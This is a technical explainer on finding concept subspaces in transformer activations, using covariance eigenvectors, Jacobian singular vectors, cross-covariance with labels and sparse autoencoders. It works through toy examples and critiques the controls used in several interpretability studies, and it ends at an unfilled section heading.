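# Finding concept subspaces in neural activations with Jacobian singular vectors and covariance eigenbases

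## Activations, concept subspaces and the matrices used to find them

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained neural network computes by studying its internals, especially its activations, which are the vectors passed from layer to layer as the network processes an input. In a language model, one activation vector may encode the current word, its part of speech, the document's topic and a prediction of what comes next, all added together in the same few thousand numbers. To separate these, researchers look for directions in activation space, or subspaces spanned by a few directions, that each represent one concept.

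One family of methods starts from two kinds of matrix that anyone with the trained model can compute. A covariance matrix describes how activations vary across inputs, and a Jacobian describes how later layers respond to small changes in an activation. Eigendecomposition of the covariance matrix and singular value decomposition of the Jacobian each give an ordered list of directions. The two lists often differ, and the top directions in either may not be meaningful to a person.

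### The residual stream

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up an embedding vector for each token, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the vector at each token position as a communication channel called the residual stream. The stream starts as the embedding. Each layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Below, $h \in \mathbb{R}^d$ is the residual stream at one layer and one token position.

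This additive structure lets layers pass different information to each other through separate subspaces, and the information stays there unless a later layer deletes it. It also means that, leaving aside the normalisation steps between layers, one could rotate $h$, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect coordinate 417 of $h$ to be more meaningful than any other direction, so the interpreter has to find directions some other way.

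### What it means for a subspace to carry a concept

A direction is a unit vector $v$, and the number $v^\top h$ measures how far $h$ extends along it. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few such vectors. If the columns of a $d \times k$ matrix $B$ are mutually orthogonal unit vectors that span the subspace, then

$$P = BB^\top$$

projects onto it: $Ph$ is the point of the subspace closest to $h$, and $(I-P)h$ is what remains. An experimenter can keep the part inside the subspace, delete it, or swap it for the same part of another activation.

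Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, treat a concept as a variable with a set of possible values (gender, profession, the speaker of a recording) and a concept subspace as the span of some basis vectors assigned to that concept. As they point out, any subspace meets this definition, useful or not, so tests are needed to identify the useful ones. They train one classifier on the activations projected into the subspace and call its accuracy retention. They train another on the remainder and call its accuracy leakage. A subspace that contains its concept has high retention and low leakage.

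Their experiment with BERT, an older text model, shows why both numbers matter. They took short biographies labelled by gender (two labels) and profession (28 labels), and estimated a subspace for each concept in two ways: from the weights of a logistic regression, and with LEACE, a method for erasing a concept from activations. Both subspaces retained as much information about the concept as the full activation. But almost none remained outside the LEACE subspace, while a great deal remained outside the logistic-regression subspace. So BERT holds the information redundantly, and more than one subspace can contain as much of it as the full activation. If someone uses a classifier to find a gender subspace and then studies its shape, they are studying only one of several candidates.

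Classifiers of this kind are called probes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label, and that researchers check for this by training a second probe on random labels. Even a probe that doesn't memorise shows only that the information is present. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention, in which researchers change the part of $h$ inside the subspace and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. The most common such intervention is steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs.

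In practice, a direction can be used to read a concept accurately without reliably controlling the model's behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) examined whether Google's Gemma model represents a gain or loss as already realised or still on paper, a distinction that affects how much risk people take next. This status could be read correctly from a direction at layer 18, even on prompts unlike those used to find it, but pushing activations along the direction did not reliably change the model's risk choices. This result covers only one concept in one model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result for truth. It broke a true/false probe into many smaller learned directions and deleted selected groups of them. Deleting a group chosen by taking into account how strongly each direction was active flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, about three times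 as often as deleting the directions best aligned with the probe's weights.

So "this subspace carries the concept" means both that the concept's values can be read from the subspace and that they can be changed there. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second. Both claims rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the view that networks represent concepts as linear subspaces, which has a lot of support and some known exceptions.

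### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

If each feature $i$ of the input has its own direction $w_i$, an activation is a sum $\sum_i x_i w_i$, where $x_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually orthogonal directions, but for far more that are nearly orthogonal. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use this room to store more features than they have dimensions, as non-orthogonal directions that are rarely active together. This causes interference, in which one active feature looks like several others being faintly active. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in small networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three, much as principal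 component analysis would. When the features were mostly absent, it represented more of them, in non-orthogonal directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues caution that it is unclear how far this carries over to real networks. If it does, no orthogonal basis can give every feature its own direction, and many of the basis directions would have to be mixtures of features.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual answer to superposition. It is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the form that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give, an encoder turns $h$ into a list $z$ of feature strengths, a decoder turns $z$ back into a reconstruction $\hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$, and training minimises

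$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat h - h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The other adds up the absolute values in $z$, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest entries of $z$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and there can be many more columns than dimensions. For example, in *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) trained dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 directions for Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. The later comparison with learned dictionaries covers whether those directions beat simpler ones on benchmarks. If the encoder and decoder are linear, there is no sparsity penalty, and there are fewer features than dimensions, the best reconstruction is the one principal component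 analysis gives.

### The covariance eigenbasis

To run principal component analysis (PCA), collect $N$ activations from ordinary text, subtract their mean $\mu$, and form the covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (h_n-\mu)(h_n-\mu)^\top = Q\Lambda Q^\top .$$

The columns $q_1, q_2, \dots$ of $Q$ are the eigenvectors, which are orthogonal unit vectors and together form the covariance eigenbasis. The diagonal entries $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ of $\Lambda$ are the variances along them. Activations vary most along $q_1$, then along $q_2$ among the directions orthogonal to $q_1$, and so on. Projecting onto the top $k$ eigenvectors gives the lowest mean squared error of any projection onto $k$ dimensions. Some methods use the second-moment matrix, which is computed without subtracting the mean. If the mean is large, the top eigenvector can then point mostly along it.

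A related operation, whitening, rescales the coordinates so that every direction has equal variance. Multiplying $h-\mu$ by $C^{-1/2}$ whitens the activations if $C$ has no zero eigenvalues. High-variance directions then no longer dominate comparisons of distances or angles. LEACE whitens the activations, finds the directions that covary with a concept's labels, and maps the result back to the original coordinates. The resulting projection is generally oblique in those coordinates, so the formula $BB^\top$ no longer describes it.

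*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found this drowning-out in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, by computing the principal components of 65,705 activations from 88 articles. At layers 3 to 5, a single direction accounted for about 93% of the variance. In randomly initialised copies of the model, run on the same text, the top direction at those layers accounted for less than 5%, so training created the imbalance. After the trained model's final normalisation step, the top direction's share was 6%.

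### The Jacobian and its singular vectors

Nothing in $C$ depends on what the later layers do with an activation. The Jacobian supplies that. Let $y = f(h)$ be some later quantity, such as the final layer's residual stream or the scores the model assigns to possible next tokens. The Jacobian is the matrix of first derivatives

$$J = \frac{\partial y}{\partial h}, \qquad f(h+\delta) \approx f(h) + J\delta ,$$

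so multiplying a small push $\delta$ by $J$ predicts the change in $y$. Its singular value decomposition (SVD) is

$$J = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad J v_i = \sigma_i u_i .$$

The right singular vectors $v_i$, the columns of $V$, are orthogonal directions in the space of $h$, and the left singular vectors $u_i$ are the corresponding directions in the space of $y$. A small step in $h$ along $v_i$ moves $y$ along $u_i$ by $\sigma_i$ times as much, where $\sigma_i$ is the singular value. The right singular vector with the largest singular value is therefore the direction in which a small step of fixed size changes $y$ most. The projection $V_r V_r^\top h$ keeps only the part of an activation that lies along the $r$ most influential directions. The $v_i$ are also the eigenvectors of $J^\top J$, so the SVD of a Jacobian is closely related to PCA, which uses the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix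 instead.

The Jacobian approximation holds only for small pushes, but steering often uses large ones. A nonlinear network also has a different Jacobian for every prompt, so a singular vector found on one prompt may not matter on the next. Some methods therefore work prompt by prompt. Others average the Jacobian over many prompts and token positions, which yields a single matrix but makes it less clear what that matrix represents. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which every Jacobian has steeply falling gains, but the gains are assigned to directions in a different shuffled order each time. The average of many such matrices has the same gain in every direction, so it loses the structure of the individual Jacobians.

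### A three-axis example

In a three-dimensional example, the activation covariance is $C = \mathrm{diag}(100, 4, 1)$ and the Jacobian is $J = \mathrm{diag}(0.1, 3, 4)$. Because both matrices are diagonal, the coordinate axes are the eigenvectors of $C$ and also the singular vectors of $J$. The two bases differ only in how they order these axes.

| Axis | Variance | Share of variance | Rank by PCA | Gain | Rank by Jacobian |
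|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 95.2% | 1 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.8% | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.0% | 3 | 4 | 1 |

PCA puts axis 1 on top. That is the right answer for someone who wants to know how activations differ across inputs, or to compress them with little error: axis 1 alone reproduces 95% of the variance. The Jacobian puts axis 3 on top, which is the right answer for someone who wants to know where a push of fixed size changes the output most. A unit push along axis 3 moves the output by 4, and the same push along axis 1 moves it by 0.1, a fortieth as much. A one-dimensional PCA summary would throw axis 3 away as noise. (Methods that combine covariance with gradients give a third answer, which has to wait for its own section.)

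The numbers are invented to make the orders opposite, but such a case is possible because gains do not determine variances. Ostrow and colleagues prove this for averaged Jacobians with a two-dimensional example. A push along one direction has the same effect in every context, while the effect of a push along the other changes sign between contexts and averages to zero. The averaged Jacobian therefore selects the consistent direction. The activation variances can be chosen freely without changing the Jacobians. If the variance is $\beta$ along the consistent direction and 1 along the other, the selected direction explains a share $\beta/(1+\beta)$ of the variance, which goes to zero as $\beta$ does. If the two variances are swapped, the share goes to one.

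Real models tend to resemble the example, at least in their high-variance directions. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that two of GPT-2's 768 dimensions hold 90% of the residual stream's variance after block 3. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) found that pushing GPT-2's activations along the eight directions of highest variance moved the output a fifth as much as pushing them along random directions. It also found that projecting activations onto their top 32 principal components raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 29.3 to 269.

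The evidence on gains is less settled. *Variance Is Not Importance* found that sensitivity, averaged over tokens, was roughly uniform across all 768 dimensions, in which case a Jacobian ranking would barely distinguish them. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that only a low-dimensional subspace has much effect on the output, and that this subspace changes with context. The two results may well be compatible. If each context has its own few sensitive directions, averaging over many contexts will spread the sensitivity out. In that case, it matters whether the Jacobian comes from one prompt or is averaged over many.

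Eigenvectors and singular vectors, including axis 1 and axis 3, are only candidates for concepts and still have to pass the tests of reading and changing. A direction can dominate the variance because of an artefact of training, and one with high gain can blend several things a person would keep apart.

### What a method requires

The methods also differ in what they ask of the user. It helps to sort them into five grades.

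1. Weights only. The user runs no text through the model at all. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues did this when they applied PCA to a model's token embeddings and found them concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions.
2. Unlabelled activations and a closed-form computation. Activation PCA is the standard case: run text forward, form $C$, take its eigenvectors.
3. Backward passes and a closed-form computation. Jacobians need derivatives, which the user gets by running the model in reverse. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) took the SVD of a form of Jacobian computed for a single prompt. Noroozi and colleagues averaged theirs over 1,000 prompts of at most 64 tokens.
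4. Labels and a closed-form computation. The user must say which examples show which value of the concept, after which a formula gives the subspace. LEACE belongs here, and so do linear discriminant analysis (which seeks directions that separate classes relative to the spread within them) and the plain averages of each class.
5. Iterative optimisation. The user fits new parameters step by step. Logistic-regression probes belong here along with SAEs, though the scale is wildly different: Noroozi and colleagues trained each of their SAEs for 7,000 steps on about 28.7 million tokens.

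A method is "training-free" if it does not fit new parameters by iterative optimisation. It may still need a labelled dataset or many backward passes. Numerical libraries compute eigenvectors and singular vectors by repeated approximation, but this does not count as training because the matrix determines the answer (up to sign, and up to ties between equal values), with no learning rate or random starting point to choose. A backward pass ordinarily yields one row of a Jacobian, so computing the full matrix for Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional stream takes 2,304 backward passes per prompt, even when the software runs many at once. Training a small logistic regression can easily take less compute.

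## Eigenvectors of covariance matrices

PCA is a natural place to start because it needs only forward passes and one eigendecomposition. Its eigenvectors describe how activations vary. The main directions of variation may also be concepts, but in some very small examples they aren't. Using labels partly solves this problem but raises new questions about what the resulting subspace contains.

### PCA on activations, step by step

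1. Pick a site in the network and run ordinary text through the model, saving one vector per token. The site may be the residual stream itself, or the output that an attention layer or an MLP (a transformer's two kinds of layer) adds to it.
2. Drop outliers. A handful of activations with enormous norms can inflate the variance along a few directions.
3. Subtract the mean $\mu$ from every vector and stack the results as the rows of an $N \times d$ matrix $A$.
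4. Compute the SVD $A = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are the eigenvectors $q_i$ of the covariance matrix $C$, and the variances are $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2/N$.
5. Choose a threshold $\tau$ and keep the smallest $k$ for which $\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i \ge \tau \sum_i \lambda_i$.
6. Compute the coordinates $q_i^\top(h-\mu)$, read the texts that score highest and lowest on each, and try to name what they share.

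Human judgement about concepts enters only at step 6. (In image generators that step is easy, because one can look at the pictures.)

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces*, used the first five steps to measure how much of the residual stream each kind of layer writes to. They collected 10 million vectors per site from models in the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 families, removed those with norms more than five standard deviations from the mean, and set $\tau = 0.99$. Attention outputs needed about 60% of the available directions, while MLP outputs and the residual stream needed more than 90%.

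They also tested whether the discarded directions matter to the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the top 39.1% of an attention output's principal components recovered 99% of the prediction quality lost by deleting the output entirely. The same recovery in the residual stream required the top 96.9% of components. Variance is therefore a fair guide to what the rest of the network uses from attention outputs, but a poor one for the residual stream, where even low-variance directions carry information the model needs.

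The explanation lies in the weights. An attention layer consists of several heads, whose outputs the layer concatenates into a matrix $Z$ and multiplies by an output projection, giving $O = ZW^O$. Along any unit direction $e$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Oe) = \mathrm{Var}(Z\hat v)\,\|v\|^2, \qquad v = W^O e,\quad \hat v = v/\|v\| .$$

The left factor comes from the heads and the right one from the projection. Wang and colleagues computed both factors along each principal component of $O$. Among the top components, the variance of $O$ follows that of $Z$, while among the lowest-variance components it falls mainly because $W^O$ shrinks those directions.

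PCA is useful here because it narrows the region to search for concepts, though it doesn't find the concepts themselves. Sixty per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions is still about 2,450, which is too many to call a concept subspace. When Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with about a million directions on attention outputs, 87% of the directions were dead, meaning they never activated over 10 million tokens. They brought that below 1% by starting the directions inside the top principal subspace and switching to an optimiser designed for sparse gradients.

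### Two features at 60 degrees

The eigenvectors themselves can be concepts only if the concepts are orthogonal, there are at most $d$ of them, and variance is a sensible measure of their importance. Superposition, if it is real, violates the first two conditions. A two-dimensional example shows what happens then.

Suppose a network has two features with unit directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ at an angle of 60 degrees. Half the time the activation is exactly $w_1$, and the other half it is exactly $w_2$. The uncentred second-moment matrix is

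$$M = \tfrac12\left(w_1w_1^\top + w_2w_2^\top\right).$$

Multiplying $M$ by the sum of the features, and using $w_1^\top w_2 = \cos 60^\circ = 0.5$, gives

$$M(w_1+w_2) = \tfrac12(1+0.5)(w_1+w_2) = 0.75\,(w_1+w_2),$$

and in the same way $M(w_1-w_2) = 0.25\,(w_1-w_2)$. The eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the eigenvectors point along the features' sum and difference. Neither is a feature. The top eigenvector is 30 degrees from both, so an activation has the same coordinate on it (0.866) whichever feature is on. The other eigenvector does tell the features apart, by sign, but anyone who labelled it from its high-scoring texts would think they had found a direction for $w_1$, when they had found one for "$w_1$ rather than $w_2$".

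Subtracting the mean doesn't help. The mean points along $w_1+w_2$, so centring removes that eigenvector and leaves only the one along $w_1-w_2$. If the features instead switch on independently, each half the time, the centred covariance is $\tfrac14(w_1w_1^\top+w_2w_2^\top)$, which is half of $M$ and has the same eigenvectors. Making one feature more common doesn't help much either. With $w_1$ on 90% of the time and $w_2$ on the remaining 10%, the top eigenvector of the second moment is within 3 degrees of $w_1$, but the other eigenvector must be orthogonal to it, which puts it 33 degrees away from $w_2$.

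A dictionary whose directions need not be orthogonal could contain both $w_1$ and $w_2$, which is the argument for SAEs.

### When eigenvalues are equal

PCA can fail to recover features even when they are orthogonal. Suppose $w_1$ and $w_2$ are orthogonal and switch on independently, each half the time. The covariance within their plane is $0.25\,I$, so every vector in the plane is an eigenvector. The features are one of infinitely many valid bases, and rounding error determines which one a numerical library returns.

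Exact ties between eigenvalues are rare in real data, but near-ties cause almost as much trouble. If two orthogonal features have variances 0.505 and 0.495, a covariance of 0.005 between them (from sampling noise, say) rotates the eigenvectors by an angle $\theta$ with $\tan 2\theta = 2(0.005)/0.01 = 1$, which is 22.5 degrees. The plane they span is still well determined, which is a reason to trust a subspace spanned by several eigenvectors more than any one of them, provided the eigenvalues drop clearly after the last one included.

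Eigenvalues can also tie when there are more features than dimensions. Suppose three unit-length features lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each is active alone a third of the time. The activations then have mean zero and covariance $0.5\,I$, so PCA returns an arbitrary pair of orthogonal axes for three concepts.

Whitening shows how the problems of angle and ties trade places. In the 60-degree example, $w_1^\top M^{-1} w_2 = 0$: after multiplication by $M^{-1/2}$ the two features are orthogonal. But the whitened second moment is the identity, so all its eigenvalues are equal and PCA has nothing left to choose with. Something beyond the covariance has to pick the features out, such as the fact that only one is on at a time. (Whitening before training an SAE, which does use sparsity, comes up again in the comparison with learned dictionaries.)

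Variance can be a misleading measure of importance because it depends partly on how often a feature is active. A feature that is active 1% of the time at strength 1 has variance 0.0099, while one active half the time at the same strength has variance 0.25. PCA ranks the common feature higher because its variance is about 25 times larger, even if the rare feature marks descriptions of medical emergencies and the common one marks past-tense sentences.

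### Covariance with labels

An interpreter often has a particular concept in mind. Naowarat and colleagues left PCA and SAEs out of their comparison of subspace estimators for this reason: either may turn up an interpretable subspace, but neither can be pointed at a given concept. The obvious repair is to replace the covariance of activations with the covariance between activations and labels. Put $n$ centred activations in the rows of $H$ and the matching labels in the rows of $Y$, and form

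$$C_{HY} = \frac1n H^\top Y .$$

If $Y$ has one column per class, with 1 for examples in the class and 0 for the rest, then column $c$ of $C_{HY}$ equals $p_c(\mu_c-\mu)$, where $p_c$ is the class's share of the data, $\mu_c$ is its mean activation, and $\mu$ is the overall mean. The left singular vectors of $C_{HY}$ with nonzero singular values therefore span the directions in which the class means differ, and for $K$ classes there are at most $K-1$ of them. Variation within classes no longer affects their order.

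In the 60-degree example, labelling each activation by its active feature gives the single direction $w_1-w_2$. This is the right direction for telling the two classes apart, but it is not a feature.

Naowarat and colleagues compared this estimator with PCA on the class means, linear discriminant analysis, logistic regression and LEACE, which whitens before computing the cross-covariance. They tested the methods on HuBERT, a speech model, with the phone (the speech sound, 39 classes) and the speaker as concepts. Discriminant analysis and logistic regression had the best retention but very high leakage. LEACE did best overall. It guarantees zero leakage on the data used to fit it, but it still leaked on held-out data.

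The best estimators found a subspace that held nearly all the phone information, but none did the same for speakers. The experimenters had estimated the speaker subspace from 40 speakers and tested it on 40 others, and the directions that best separated the first group were different from those that separated the second. Using 1,172 speakers while keeping 40 dimensions helped only a little. Allowing more dimensions, up to 700, helped steadily but let phone information into the speaker subspace. A labelled covariance therefore captures what separates the labelled classes, which can differ from the concept in general when those classes are only a sample.

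### Cross-covariance subspaces for in-context tasks

The most detailed causal test of a cross-covariance subspace in a language model concerns in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer model, on 34 factual relations, such as country to capital, with 90 held-out queries for each. Every prompt gave 12 examples of one relation and then a query.

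They used patching to choose a layer. They ran each query with a clean prompt and with a corrupted one (for instance, with the answers in the examples shuffled), copied the residual stream at the query token from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measured how much accuracy recovered. Patching had no effect before layer 15 and worked well only after layer 21. They chose layer 30 and took the SVD of $C_{HY}$ there. Each row of $Y$ was the unembedding vector of the answer's first token, which is the vector the model multiplies with the final residual stream to score that token as the next word. The top left singular vectors, kept until they accounted for 98% of the sum of squared singular values, spanned a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions out of 4,096.

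They then patched only the part of the activation inside the subspace,

$$\tilde h = h_{\text{corr}} + P\,(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corr}}),$$

and, for comparison, only the part outside it.

| What the experimenters patched | Dimensions | Accuracy | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Concept subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Everything outside it | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |
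| Whole activation | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| (Clean prompt) | | 66.0% | 100% |

In another experiment, they patched in activations from a prompt for a different relation and counted how often the model's answer followed the new relation. The answer followed it 58.8% of the time with the learned subspace, 2.3% with a random subspace of the same dimension, 3.3% with a subspace estimated from unrelated relations, and 2.5% with no patch.

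The random subspace is a weak control because a random 73-dimensional subspace contains on average only $73/4096 = 1.8\%$ of the squared length of any fixed vector, so patching it barely changes the activation. The subspace from unrelated relations is a more informative control because it comes from the same estimator and still fails.

The subspace may carry the answer itself, in which case patching it restores the answer without restoring the inferred task. It was chosen to covary with the output vectors of answer tokens, not relation labels, and layer 30 is almost at the output. Its dimension also suggests this, because the average activations of 34 relations differ in at most 33 dimensions, so a subspace of 68 or more dimensions must also hold variation within relations.

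Tang and colleagues have evidence that the subspace encodes relation identity. They wrote prompts for five relations in three formats and measured how cleanly the activations clustered, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means the clusters overlap. The score for clustering by relation rose from 0.112 in the full space to 0.411 in the subspace, while the score for clustering by format fell from 0.129 to about zero. The subspace most likely holds both the relation and the answer.

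The rest of the activation also affects accuracy, despite the zero in the table. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues took the difference between the activations with and without examples in the prompt, and added parts of it to the run without examples. With 12 examples, adding the part inside the subspace brought accuracy to about 66%, and adding the part outside it brought accuracy to 58%, compared with 75% for the full prompt.

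The theory in the same paper doesn't quite justify the estimator. In a linear model where each task $t$ has a coefficient vector $U\beta_t$ and the inputs have covariance $\Lambda$, the cross-moments between inputs and outputs are $\Lambda U\beta_t$. Recovering the span of $U$ requires multiplying them by $\Lambda^{-1}$. The SVD of $C_{HY}$ omits this step, which biases the estimate towards high-variance directions. With the variances of the earlier three-axis example (100, 4 and 1), a concept direction halfway between axes 1 and 3 would be estimated as less than one degree from axis 1. Tang and colleagues call their subspace equivalent to the one from a linear probe's weights, but for an ordinary least-squares probe this holds in general only if the activations are already white. The bias may not harm patching, since a patch has to restore the directions in which activations move when the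 answer changes, but it does matter for finding the directions from which a later layer reads.

The result carried over to another model, Qwen2.5-7B, where patching a 45-dimensional subspace recovered 83.7% of the gap and patching everything outside it lowered accuracy. It carried over less well to another task, in which the model had to infer the target language from examples of English words with French or Spanish translations. There, a 92-dimensional subspace recovered 40.5% of the gap, compared with 72.0% for the whole activation.

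### Subspaces that persist across layers and contexts

Researchers can also look for shared structure without using answers as targets. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a reverse dictionary task. The model sees example descriptions paired with words, then must produce the word for a new description, such as "dried grape". The test items came from a database of 1,854 everyday objects. Llama-3.1-70B was right 74.6% of the time after one example and 88.0% after 24.

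They ran PCA separately at each layer, kept the components that explained 95% of the variance, and compared the resulting subspaces between layers. Up to about layer 40 of 80 the subspaces changed quickly, and after that they overlapped heavily. For layers 38 to 79 they then computed one shared set of coordinates by generalised canonical correlation analysis (GCCA). If $X_\ell$ holds the centred activations at layer $\ell$, one row per query, GCCA finds a matrix $G$ with orthonormal columns and a projection $W_\ell$ for each layer that minimise

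$$\sum_\ell \|G - X_\ell W_\ell\|_F^2 .$$

$G$ is a description of the queries that each of these layers can reproduce linearly. To decide how many columns to keep, Xu and colleagues shuffled the queries independently at each layer 500 times and kept the components that exceeded the shuffled baseline. For Llama-3.1-70B, that left 1,180 of 8,192 dimensions.

The subspace is thus shared across layers by construction. To test whether it is also shared across contexts, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis with different sets of examples in the prompt and compared which objects were close to each other. The agreement between contexts rose with the number of examples and levelled off at about 24. They also took the difference between two objects in one context, rotated it into the subspace of another context, and added it there. This pushed the model's answer from one object towards the other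 nearly as well as a difference taken from the same context.

Patching the subspace at about layer 40 recovered 90.9% of the right word's lost log-probability when the examples had wrong descriptions, 87.8% when they had wrong words, and 98.2% when the query was wrong. Deleting the subspace lowered the right word's log-probability by more than 1 at the most affected layers, which cuts its probability to about a third or less. Keeping only the subspace left performance nearly intact except in the last layers. Patching or deleting a random subspace of the same dimension had a much smaller effect, and keeping only a random subspace preserved much less performance.

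That baseline controls for the number of dimensions but not for variance. A random 1,180-dimensional subspace contains 14% of an activation's squared length on average, whereas one found using the top principal components will usually contain far more. Patching or deleting the latter is therefore a bigger intervention. A random subspace that captured the same amount of variance would be a fairer baseline. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure favours high-variance structure that is consistent across layers, and may overlook information that has neither property.

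In the smallest model they tested, Qwen2.5-3B, random subspaces often matched or beat the GCCA subspace. They interpret this as a sign that small models rely on more diffuse representations. Another possible explanation is the size of the subspace. The shuffling test selected 1,537 of that model's 2,048 dimensions, or 75%, compared with 14% to 36% in the other models, and a random subspace of that size also spans three quarters of the dimensions. Size would explain why the results were close, but it alone can't explain why the random subspaces sometimes did better.

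### Concepts in the tail of the unembedding spectrum

All the methods so far favour directions of high variance or high covariance. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, argue that concepts lie elsewhere, in the tail of a spectrum. The spectrum in question belongs to the unembedding vectors. Stack the unembedding vectors of $m$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $W_U$. The spectrum is that of

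$$\Sigma = \tfrac1m\, W_U^\top W_U + \tau I ,$$

where $\tau$ is now a small constant that keeps $\Sigma$ invertible. Acharya and colleagues call it a covariance, although it is an uncentred second moment. Centring it made little difference to their results.

They began with a different question. In 2024 Park, Choe and Veitch had proposed measuring angles between concept directions with the causal inner product,

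$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top\Sigma^{-1}v = (\Sigma^{-1/2}u)^\top(\Sigma^{-1/2}v),$$

which is the ordinary inner product after whitening by $\Sigma$ (their version uses the centred covariance). The motivation resembles the 60-degree example, where whitening made two oblique features orthogonal. Under their assumptions, concepts that can vary independently of each other are orthogonal in this inner product.

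If the causal inner product is the right geometry, whitening should help carry a concept direction from one language to another. Acharya and colleagues tested this on 17 models and four language pairs, 68 combinations in all. The plain method finds the rotation that best maps one language's vectors onto the other's. The whitened method does the same after multiplying the vectors by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. As a control, they also whitened with matrices that had the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ but random eigenvectors. Whitening with the real $\Sigma$ beat the plain method 50.3% of the time, and whitening with the control matrices beat it 51.0% of the time ($p = 0.95$ for a difference). Whitening of either kind hardly changed the score, so there was no benefit to attribute to the eigenvectors or the eigenvalues. This is evidence against using the causal inner product to carry concepts between languages,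 but it has little bearing on other uses.

Acharya and colleagues measured how concept directions are distributed over the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. They took 27 concepts defined by word pairs, such as verb forms and translations, and for each computed the average difference $v$ between the final-layer activations of the paired words. If $u_1, u_2, \dots$ are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ in order of decreasing eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, the share of $v$'s squared length along $u_i$ is $E_i = (v^\top u_i)^2/\|v\|^2$. They plotted the running total of $E_i$ against the running share of the eigenvalue sum. The curve follows the diagonal if $E_i$ is proportional to $\lambda_i$, and runs below it if $v$ lies more along the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. The Gini deviation is the signed area between the curve and the diagonal, which is negative when the curve is below. Its mean was $-0.282$,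 and it was negative for all 17 models ($p = 3.8\times10^{-9}$).

That p-value comes from testing the models against the diagonal, which is the wrong baseline. A random direction spreads its length evenly over all $d$ eigenvectors, while the first few eigenvalues make up most of the total, so its curve also runs below the diagonal. For example, with eigenvalues 100, 4 and 1, a direction with equal shares on all three axes has a Gini deviation of $-0.31$. In the 17 models, random directions scored between $-0.16$ and $-0.28$.

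Acharya and colleagues report this and run the proper control, comparing concepts with random directions in the same eigenbasis. Concepts lie further into the tail than random directions in 13 of 17 models, with a mean gap of $-0.082$. A random direction would therefore account for about $-0.20$ of the headline $-0.282$.

The remaining evidence is suggestive. If the models were independent, a result that holds in 13 of 17 would give a p-value of about 0.05 on a simple sign test. But nine of those 13 belong to the Qwen family, so they are not independent. The exceptions are the two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE. Counted by family, the result holds in four and fails in three.

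Averaging differences might cancel shared high-variance components, so Acharya and colleagues repeated the measurement with directions from SAEs and linear probes. The values were also negative, but again relative to the diagonal. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe directions averaged $-0.185$, compared with $-0.175$ for random directions.

A companion result with a better control uses the same word pairs, but takes the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors instead of their activations. These differences are weighted toward the high end of the spectrum, with mean Gini deviations between $+0.05$ and $+0.10$ in four models, whereas differences between random pairs of tokens scored between $-0.07$ and $-0.12$. So a concept's direction in the output vocabulary and its direction in the activations do seem to be distributed differently across this basis.

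They also tested whether the position matters for steering by splitting each concept vector into its components on the top and bottom tenth of the eigenvectors. In Gemma-2-2B, at the strength where the contrast was clearest, injecting the top part raised perplexity by 4.8% and the bottom part by 1.8%. Four of five models showed a significant difference in this direction, within a range of strengths chosen after the experiment. They did not test whether the less disruptive part still changes the concept as intended.

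### Whether the warning about PCA follows

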